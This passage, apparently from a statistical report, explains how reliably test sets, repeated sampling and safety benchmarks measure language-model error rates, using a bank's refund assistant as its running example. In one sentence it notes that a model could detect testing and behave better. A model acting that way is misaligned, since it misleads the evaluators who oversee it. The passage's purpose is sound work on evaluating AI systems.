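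A tester might instead try to remove the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this unless the lower temperature is the one under study. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0. This removes the variance within cases but triples the variance between cases, from 1/12 to 1/4, and reruns can't reduce the variance between cases. Lowering the temperature can also change the average accuracy, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are instead spread evenly from a third to 100%.

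Many scores also average over several tasks, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), which studied tests covering several languages and tasks, found that variation between tasks may account for most of the variance in an overall score. Error bars that leave out this variation are too narrow for any claim about tasks in general.

### Sixteen thousand answers about 29 patients

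Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written patient cases from a medical manual (*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026). Each model worked through every case three times, and medical students marked the answers. The 16,254 responses work out to 258 questions per model in each run, or about nine per case.

The study has 774 responses from each model, but these come from three runs of the same 258 questions about 29 patients. Testing 20 other models adds no new patients either. The questions about each patient are also related. They go from possible diagnoses to treatment, and the model's earlier answers stay in view, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Some patients were hard for models from every developer. For estimating one model's accuracy on patients of this kind, its responses are therefore equivalent to somewhere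 between 29 and 258 independent questions. If its accuracy is 85% and each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is between 2.2 points (258 questions) and 6.6 points (29).

Some of the published intervals are far narrower. One composite score, from 0 to 1, rewards models for doing about equally well at every stage. Models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 on it, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.76, and the others averaged 0.67. The reasoning group's sample size of 33 is 11 models times three runs, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the average would vary with different patients. It also counts three runs of one model as if they were runs of three different models.

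The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the scores, because both groups had the same patients and a harder set would probably have lowered both averages. The study's main finding also doesn't depend on small differences. Models often had failure rates above 80% when listing possible diagnoses, counting any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure, and they did much better at naming the final diagnosis. But 29 patients are too few to estimate a model's accuracy to within a percentage point or two, no matter how many answers the model gives.

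### What deeper sampling finds

Two studies from 2026 sent models the same prompts many times to examine variation within a case. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each risk category. The prompts are requests that a model should refuse or handle carefully. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as an ordinary benchmark might require. It then answered each one 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model judged the answers, and any answer that it didn't label safe and coherent counted as a failure.

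When each model answered each prompt three times, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. The average failure rate was still 14.4%, because a small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures. With more answers, models sometimes failed on many prompts that had looked safe, even at temperature zero. Three good answers are weak evidence about a single prompt, since a model that fails on it 10% of the time will still give three good answers in a row 73% of the time. Most estimates of the failure rate on individual prompts stabilized after 20 to 50 answers. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

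Broadwater also reports that average failure rates rose as the number of answers grew. If the runs are independent, the average rate over all answers should stay about the same, because a model's first three answers are no better on average than its next 97. More answers will turn up more prompts with at least one failure, but that doesn't raise the average rate, so a consistent rise would need another explanation.

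The same problem affects the most striking result in the follow-up, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). The paper used about 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model at temperature zero. Google's small Gemma 3N model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 with three answers per prompt, but they failed in 19.5% and 7.8% of the 9,000 answers.

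Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The benchmark score gives half credit to an answer that avoids harm without clearly refusing, while the failure rate counts it as a complete failure. With the half-credit rule applied to the 9,000 answers, Gemma scores about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Those figures are still at least four standard errors below the three-answer scores, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the two tests differed in how they judged or combined the answers.

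Broadwater's failure rates also depend heavily on the definition of failure, dropping to 5.4% and 1.3% if only harmful answers count. The second report shares the first's author, method and calibration results, so it isn't an independent check. The two reports establish fairly well that a model can handle a prompt correctly several times and then fail on it, which one run of the bank's 300 cases wouldn't reveal.

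### Failures per prompt and per response

Repeated runs create another ambiguity, because the tester can count either failed cases or failed answers. Kaur analyses an old but clear example from Anthropic's document on Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and flagged four, or 1.2% (exact 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Claude 2 had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, and the document doesn't give the number of bad ones. For one flagged prompt, Anthropic says that about half of the responses had gone wrong.

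If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Gizmodo reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four cases, which a reader would naturally take to mean one response per prompt.

Suppose the bank runs each of its 300 disputes five times, and nine disputes get at least one wrong verdict. The failure rate per dispute is 3%, but the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.6% (9 of 1,500) to 3% (45 of 1,500). The rate per answer estimates the chance that a customer who asks once gets a wrong verdict. The rate per dispute shows what share of disputes the assistant can't be trusted to get right every time, and it tends to rise with the number of runs, because each run is another chance to fail. The bank should report the number of runs and both counts.

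### Wrong answer keys

More cases and more runs won't fix errors in the expected answers. Suppose the staff misjudged six of the 300 disputes in the answer key. An assistant that judged every dispute correctly would score 98%, and an assistant could score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the staff.

The assistant's true accuracy could be higher or lower than its score of 97%. If it was right about all six disputes where the key is wrong, only three of its nine recorded failures are real, and its accuracy on these cases is 99%. If it made the same mistake as the staff all six times, six wrong answers were marked correct, so it made 15 real errors and its accuracy is 95%. Because the only possible verdicts are refund and no refund, its true accuracy on these cases must lie between 95% and 99%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, and the Wilson intervals for the two extremes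 together run from 91.9% to 99.7%. Collecting more disputes would narrow each interval, but if the staff kept making mistakes at the same rate, the gap between 95% and 99% would remain.

In the better case, only a third of the assistant's apparent failures are real, and the difference has been even larger on some published test sets. Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions in fifteen published sets. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model answered differently from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to answer. The table shows the results for two sets of school mathematics problems and one set of pronoun puzzles.

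| Test set | Questions before | Removed | Corrected | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

On SVAMP, the average failure rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6%, so most of the apparent failures came from faults in the test. On GSM8K, the rate started at 3.4%, close to the bank's result, and fell to 1.9%. The paper's text gives the faulty share of GSM8K as 5%, but its counts work out to 9%. On the pronoun puzzles, nearly all of the failures were real. The bank can't tell from its score which of these sets its own test set resembles.

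GSM8K also had 27 faulty questions, but the models averaged 10.1 errors, so they must have given the expected answer to many of the faulty questions. Perhaps they interpreted an ambiguous question as its writer intended, or the question was in their training data.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method misses any question on which every model agrees with a wrong answer key. People who check keys also make mistakes. Vendrow's team and another team both reviewed the same 100 mathematics questions, and their reviews differed on one, because an expert on the other team had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

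Rechecking the nine failures would take the bank an hour or so and is worth doing, especially if most of them come from one template, because a single misread rule could put the wrong verdict on all ten variants. But rechecking only the failures can only raise the score, since the 291 passes go unchecked. If the key is wrong for six of those passes, a check of 30 random passes would miss all six about half the time. A second expert who judged all 300 disputes without seeing the key would be much more likely to find them.

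## What a clean result proves

Suppose a second expert confirms the bank's answer key and finds that the assistant's nine wrong verdicts were all minor, each sending a customer to look for an unnecessary receipt. None was a serious error, such as telling a customer that no refund is due after a thief has emptied their account. The bank therefore has a clean result for serious errors, with none in 300 cases, and would like to conclude that the assistant almost never makes them.

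Most of the calculations below again assume that the bank has a correct answer key and independent cases drawn from real use. They also assume that the system won't change, which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists among the conditions for a simple estimate of this kind. These calculations therefore show the most the bank could learn from its test.

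### The rule of three

If the assistant makes serious errors at a rate p, it gets through one case without a serious error with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 cases, the bound is 0.99%. Taking logarithms gives a simpler approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

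Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They stressed that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated the rule, for groups of more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

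| Clean cases | Exact bound | 3/n | Serious errors per million uses at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 2,990 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 |

The last column gives the expected number of errors if the true rate is as high as the bound. The true rate may be far lower, but an assistant that passes all 300 cases could still give a seriously wrong answer to 9,900 of every million customers.

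The bound is one-sided, so the full 5% error allowance covers the case where the true rate is above it. A two-sided interval, like those used earlier for the 97% score, would allow only 2.5% for that case and put the upper limit at 1.2%. A Bayesian calculation makes almost no difference here, because under a uniform prior, 299 clean cases give the same bound that the rule gives for 300.

A clean result proves less when the cases are related. For the earlier set of 30 templates with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.99% to 1.4%. If the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the bank effectively has 30 cases and the bound is 9.5%. A clean result can't show which of these bounds applies, because only failures could show whether failures cluster.

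The developers might also fix the nine minor errors, run the same cases again and get all 300 right. The rule of three doesn't apply to that result, because they changed the assistant until those cases passed. Zhao distinguishes testing to find and remove faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail, and illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed in those products were of a kind that each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of repairs is therefore a poor guide to the remaining failure rate. The bank would need 300 fresh cases to claim the 1% bound for errors of every kind.

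### How often a flawed assistant passes

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in one dispute in 1,000. The chance that 300 random cases contain no such error is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The chance is 97% if the error rate is one in 10,000, and 4.9% if it is one in 100. Most assistants with a one-in-1,000 error rate would pass the bank's test, as would nearly all with a one-in-10,000 rate.

To bring the 74% chance of missing the error below 5%, the bank would need 2,995 cases, which would take its staff ten months to write at 300 a month. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 disputes, it would need 29,956 cases, which would take more than eight years at the same rate.

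*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when their tools fail at random, ran into this problem. Its three lowest failure rates produced no tool failures in any of 90 batches of trials. A batch of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures at a rate of one in 1,000, and a 99.5% chance at one in 10,000. A curve drawn through those batches would have seemed to show how the models behave when failures are very rare, although no failures had occurred. The paper calls this the "empty-tail artifact" and treats counting the actual failures at each rate as a standard check.

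### How far a clean result should shift belief

The rule of three gives a limit, but it doesn't tell the bank how much more confident to be than it was before the test. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur calls a model dangerous if it fails at some rate p, and acceptable if it fails at a fraction r of that rate, usually half. For n clean cases, the ratio is

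[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ,

and for exactly one failure in n cases it is

(1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The table applies these formulas to the bank's 300 cases, with r at one half and even odds before the test.

| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | Ratio, no failures | Chance of danger afterwards | Ratio, one failure | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.22 | 18% | 0.44 | 31% |
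| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.86 | 46% | 1.72 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.985 | 49.6% | 1.97 | 66% |

For rare failures, the ratio for a clean result is close to e^(−np(1 − r)), so it depends mainly on np, the average number of failures a dangerous model would produce. At a failure rate of one in 100, the bank would expect three failures from a dangerous model, so seeing none is informative. At one in 10,000, it would expect 0.03, so either model would almost certainly produce a clean result, and the bank learns almost nothing about which one it has. The ratio for a single failure approaches 2, because a model with half the failure rate is half as likely to produce that failure.

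Kaur works out the rate at which the two results carry equal weight, measured by the logarithm of the ratio. It is approximately

ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)),

which for the bank is 0.23%, or about one in 430. If the feared rate is lower than this, one failure outweighs a clean sheet.

Above that rate, Kaur says, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, and gives the example of a 520-prompt test with a dangerous rate of 1%. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread. A dangerous model would produce about five failures on average and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single failure also favours the acceptable model, by nearly seven to one. Kaur notes that one failure stops being evidence of danger at twice the crossing rate. For the bank, a clean result can therefore outweigh a failure that points the other way only if the dangerous rate is between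 0.23% and 0.46%.

The choice of one half for r also matters a good deal. If "acceptable" meant a rate of zero, one failure would rule out an acceptable rate. But a clean result would still be weak evidence about rare failures, because no choice of acceptable rate can bring its ratio below (1 − p)ⁿ. For a feared rate of one in 1,000, that limit is the 74% given earlier, which lowers a 50% probability of danger to 43% at best.

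How small the ratio needs to be depends on the costs. Suppose launching a dangerous assistant would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the bank should launch only if the ratio is 0.01 or less. With r at one half, this takes 915 clean cases for a feared rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. If the feared rate is one in 100, the bank's 300 clean cases would justify a launch only if launching a dangerous assistant cost at most 4.5 times as much as the delay. If the feared rate is one in 1,000, the limit falls to 1.2 times. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible test. Even a clean result on all of them wouldn't halve the odds of danger if the feared rate were below about one in 72,000.

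These results assume independent cases, a fixed failure rate and a fixed rule for counting failures. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers would raise the failure rate, possibly enough for a small test to reveal it, but the conclusion would then cover borderline answers too. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better, a clean result is weaker evidence of reliability than the formula implies.

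Kaur extends the formula to testers who actively try to provoke a failure. Suppose an expert who spends a day on this would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. One unsuccessful day then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A passive test for a one-in-1,000 failure would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it. But the whole day counts as a single trial, however many prompts the expert tries, because each attempt builds on the last. The 90% figure also needs evidence, ideally from trying the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. And if the expert would succeed against 85% of acceptable models too, the ratio is 0.67 and the unsuccessful day is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. Such a search tests whether a fault exists, and estimating how often it occurs in real use takes a different kind of targeted sampling.

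### Eight safety suites

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight published suites of safety tests, the largest with 2,100 questions. For five of them, the table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate would produce no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate that a clean result would support.

| Suite | Prompts | Falsely clean at 1 in 100 | Falsely clean at 1 in 1,000 | Bound if clean |
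|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.14% |

If a model fails on at least one prompt in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have that many. None is large enough to do the same for a failure rate of one in 1,000. A rate of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest suite has.

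Comparing two models is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If a new model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the eight suites' chances of detecting the improvement range from 15% to 59%. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite can be large enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time and still be too small to confirm that it is safer than the previous version.

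The audit examines the suites' sizes, not any model's results on them. Kaur assumes the failure rates and treats the prompts as independent, which makes suites built from templates look more informative than they are. The suites also measure different things: XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The broad conclusion depends only on the number of prompts. Suites of this size can provide good evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones. Kaur objects to critics who call such tests nearly worthless, and the figures support that objection for common failures.

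### Failure-free hours and miles

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software decades earlier. They usually ask for the probability that a system will get through a given period, or a given number of uses, without failing. Under a uniform prior, the distribution of p after n clean cases has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over it gives the probability that the next m uses will also be free of failures:

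(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half for any sizeable n. After 300 clean cases, the bank can be 99.7% confident of serving the next customer without a serious error, but only 50.1% confident of doing so for all of the next 300. The chance falls to 9% for 3,000 customers and 0.03% for a million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the continuous-time version in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running that long again. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that the system would last another billion.

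In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long a test would take. A system that just meets a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

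Their paper also describes an exception for systems that receive few inputs, and the refund assistant comes close to it. The testing time needed depends on the number of inputs a system handles, and a flight controller handles ten or more every second. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing to meet the same requirement, and one that receives one input a month would need 16 days. The refund assistant makes one decision per dispute, and the bank can test it on thousands of disputes in parallel, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each output is right, and the bank will spend most of its time doing that and writing the cases.

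*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the rule to self-driving cars, counting miles instead of cases. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same calculation gives just under four million miles.

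Even these distances are enough only if the cars drive perfectly. If the cars cause deaths at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries to show that the cars are safe.

### Stronger conclusions from prior knowledge

All of these calculations assume that the tester knows nothing about the system beforehand, which is rarely true. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. But he considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier confidence, since no one would develop an autonomous car without plenty of precautions. The bank also knows something about its assistant before the test begins.

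Statisticians have another reason to include this knowledge in the calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that when no events have occurred, different priors meant to represent ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. After 300 clean cases, the uniform prior implies an average of about 3,300 serious errors per million uses, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, implies about 1,700. The article recommends being "candid" instead of conservative and putting everything one knows into the prior. This is sensible advice for the bank's own decisions, but an outsider has to trust that the bank based its prior on knowledge rather than hope.

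Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a compromise in which the assessor supplies only a degree of confidence that the system has met some engineering goal, rather than a whole prior distribution. The method then uses the prior that fits this confidence and gives the least favourable conclusion. In their example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor wants to prove that the car is at least as safe as one. This takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, if the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the goal, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10%.

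The bank could use the same method to show that serious errors occur at most once in 1,000 disputes. Suppose its goal was one in 100,000. The least favourable prior places the good possibility exactly at the goal and the bad one just above the 1-in-1,000 limit. Each clean case then multiplies the odds in favour of the good possibility by (1 − 0.00001)/(1 − 0.001), which is the inverse of Kaur's ratio with r = 1/100.

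| Confidence in the goal before the test | Confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit after 300 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 57% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 92% | 755 |

Strong prior knowledge reduces the 2,995 cases from the rule of three to about a quarter of that number. But the 300 cases add only two or three percentage points to the final 92%, and the rest was there before the test. Littlewood and Strigini found much the same in an example where an observer tests a system for a thousand hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million. In one version, the observer had to start at 45.8% to reach 50% after the test.

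Strong prior confidence can also become a disadvantage after a failure. For one claim about deaths per mile, Zhao and colleagues find that after a single death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. This is because the least favourable prior allows for the possibility that a car meeting the goal is almost perfect, and a death would be very unlikely with such a car.

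One possible reason to start at 90% for a language model is a belief that the system has no faults. Anyone who gives this a 50% chance must also give at least a 50% chance to a million uses without a failure, compared with 0.03% under the uniform prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts this possibility for simple protection software, but says that driving software can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. The same applies to a language model that has to interpret whatever a customer writes.

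A developer's record is weaker evidence that its next product will be reliable than it seems. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing was known beforehand about its success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good assistants in a row would therefore give the sixth an 86% chance of being good, but only if it is the same kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

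The same difficulty arises when a developer updates a product without renaming it. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and the developer then changes the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% sure the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the original did, because the assessor started with direct confidence that the original met the engineering goal and now has only a doubtful comparison between the two versions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a change of season as the same kind of problem. A bank whose supplier replaces the underlying model would have to say how sure it is that the new model is no worse on stolen accounts, and why.

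Inspecting a model or proving it reliable could in principle supply the missing confidence. But Zhao and colleagues write that most established methods for gaining assurance can't be used with machine learning, and Kaur leaves open how much findings about a model's internal workings should change our confidence in it. Scores on other tests are also evidence, but mostly about common tasks. Serious errors on unusual disputes could be as rare and as hard to see in those tests as in the bank's own.

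The most promising source of prior knowledge is a safeguard outside the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could rest on a simple subsystem that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional means because it doesn't use machine learning. The bank could add a fixed rule that sends a dispute to staff whenever the account record contains a theft report and the assistant's verdict is "no refund". Programmers can check such a rule exhaustively if it uses the record and not the model's interpretation of the customer's message. The rule would justify high confidence about reported thefts, but the bank would still need evidence for thefts missing from the record.

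## Which population hand-written cases stand for

The 1% bound on serious errors and the interval around the 97% score both assume that the bank's 300 disputes were drawn at random from real use, but staff wrote them. It is therefore unclear which disputes the 300 represent, or how much the assistant's accuracy on them could differ from its accuracy with customers.

### Random samples and judgement samples

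A random sample is selected from a population by chance, and each member has a known probability of selection. The bank would have a random sample if a computer picked 300 of last year's disputes at random from a numbered list. Every hand-built case set is a judgement sample, which means that people decide what to include.

The standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes that the disputes were drawn at random. When a computer draws them that way, we can calculate the probability of an unusually easy batch, even if nobody knows what makes a dispute easy. We can't do this for disputes written by staff, because staff don't choose their topics at random. A writer who finds stolen cards more interesting than late parcels may write thirty disputes about stolen cards, and the formula doesn't account for that.

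Survey researchers learned this from experience, as Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) recount in the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*. Early surveys often used areas that matched the whole country on known characteristics. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman criticised an Italian sample of this kind, which matched the country's averages on the seven characteristics its designers had controlled but often matched poorly on others. The bank's 300 disputes could likewise match real ones on amount, type of shop and type of card but differ in how clearly customers explain what happened.

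A judgement sample can also give good results for years and then fail. The magazine *Literary Digest* had predicted the winner of every American presidential election since 1920. In 1936 it sent out 10 million ballots, got 2.3 million back and named the wrong winner. George Gallup got that election right with a quota sample, in which interviewers choose whom to question as long as they fill set numbers for each group. In 1948 Gallup and the other two leading pollsters used quotas and were all wrong. A later review found that the interviewers had chosen somewhat too many educated and well-off people.

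Baker and colleagues say that any conclusion from a judgement sample depends on assumptions about how the sample relates to the population. They don't call such samples useless, but they say researchers should state these assumptions and what happens if they are wrong. The bank's least demanding assumption is that its staff would write another 300 disputes similarly. The interval from 94.4% to 98.4% then applies to NIST's generalized accuracy, with disputes written by these staff as the population. A claim about customers needs a further argument connecting the disputes staff write to the ones customers send.

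### Why more cases don't remove bias

A test score can differ from accuracy in real use because of sampling error or bias. Bias is the gap that would remain after averaging the scores from a great many case sets written in the same way. A confidence interval uses only the number of cases and the variation in their results, so it measures sampling error but not bias.

Suppose the assistant is right in 97% of the disputes that staff would write but only 94.5% of those that customers send. The bias is 2.5 percentage points, and writing more cases has this effect:

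| Staff-written cases | Wilson's interval if 97% are right | Includes the true 94.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 94.4% to 98.4% | Barely |
| 3,000 | 96.3% to 97.6% | No |
| 30,000 | 96.8% to 97.2% | No |

As the staff write more cases, the interval narrows around the wrong number. The typical total error, √(bias² + SE²), is 2.7 points for 300 cases and can never fall below the bias of 2.5 points. A random sample of about 72 real disputes would be as accurate as the staff's 300 cases, and a random sample of 83 would be as accurate as any number of cases the staff could write.

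Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) document an extreme real example in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. A COVID-19 survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week. Its estimate of vaccine uptake in April 2021 was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would give on average. By May, it overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, compared with official records. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high. A survey that recruited about 1,000 people more carefully was off by 4.2 points at that time, and its intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

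Bradley and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the total error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and the quantity, in this case vaccination. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size, which is 0.00006 for roughly 255 million American adults. An error of 17 points from 250,000 responses requires a ρ of only about 0.01. That slight a tendency for vaccinated people to respond more often would be hard to notice, but in a population that large it outweighs the benefit of almost any number of responses.

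The formula applies directly when people pick the test cases from a log. It is only an analogy for invented disputes, which were never in the log. But if staff tend to write disputes that the assistant gets right, the test set will still overstate the assistant's reliability.

The survey errors also grew, from a few points in January to 17 in May. A biased case set can therefore mislead a bank even if the bank uses it only to track changes over time, because the bias may change too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37% on average, and a carefully designed survey with 2,700 did better but was still off by 14%.

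### How published benchmarks choose their cases

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 43.3% included items written by hand, the most common source, and 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks. The reviewers also recorded how each benchmark's makers chose their items from all those they could have used.

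| Method | How the makers choose items | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | They map out the task and pick items to cover it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | They keep the items that meet fixed rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | They take what is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | They define a pool and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% figure for convenience sampling is the sum of two numbers in the paper's results, the 12.3% that used it alone and "another 27.0%" that combined it with something else. Elsewhere, the paper gives 27.0% as the total share that used convenience sampling, which is inconsistent with that sum.

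The percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently classified 46 of the papers, and their answers about the sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average. Agreement was lower only on the question of how realistic the task was. Random sampling seems to be uncommon, but the difference between 27% and 39% is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Even a randomly drawn test set may not represent real use, because its makers choose the pool it is drawn from. One benchmark in the review tests how well models rewrite informal text in academic prose, using random passages from an archive of scientific papers. Its results can support conclusions about passages in that archive, but the requests people send to a writing assistant may be quite different. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

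Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of convenience sampling with AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable by hand, so a test built from them wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. The bank's set would have a similar problem if staff took their disputes from a training manual, where each example is written to illustrate one rule.

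The staff's disputes count as a targeted sample if the staff worked from a list of dispute types. With such a list, the bank can compare the mix of types in its test set with the mix in real use and correct for any difference.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

The accuracy in real use can differ from the accuracy on the set for three reasons. The types of case can occur in different proportions, the real cases of a given type can be harder or easier, and some real cases can belong to types missing from the set. The formula needs these symbols:

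- A_set is the accuracy on the case set, and A_real is the accuracy in real use.
- k stands for any type of case that the set contains.
- w_k is the share of the set that belongs to type k.
- a_k is the accuracy on the set's cases of type k.
- r_k is the accuracy on real cases of type k.
- C is the case coverage, the share of real use that belongs to types in the set.
- u_k is the share of type k within that covered part of real use.
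- R is the accuracy on the covered part of real use, which equals Σ u_k r_k.
- r_0 is the accuracy on real cases of the missing types.

The symbol Σ means adding up over all types in the set. The gap is then

A_real − A_set = Σ (u_k − w_k) a_k + Σ u_k (r_k − a_k) + (1 − C)(r_0 − R).

The three terms are the effects of mix, difficulty and missing types. We can check the formula by adding them in turn to A_set, which is Σ w_k a_k. Adding the mix term gives Σ u_k a_k, adding the difficulty term gives R, and adding the missing-types term gives C × R + (1 − C) × r_0, which is the accuracy over all of real use.

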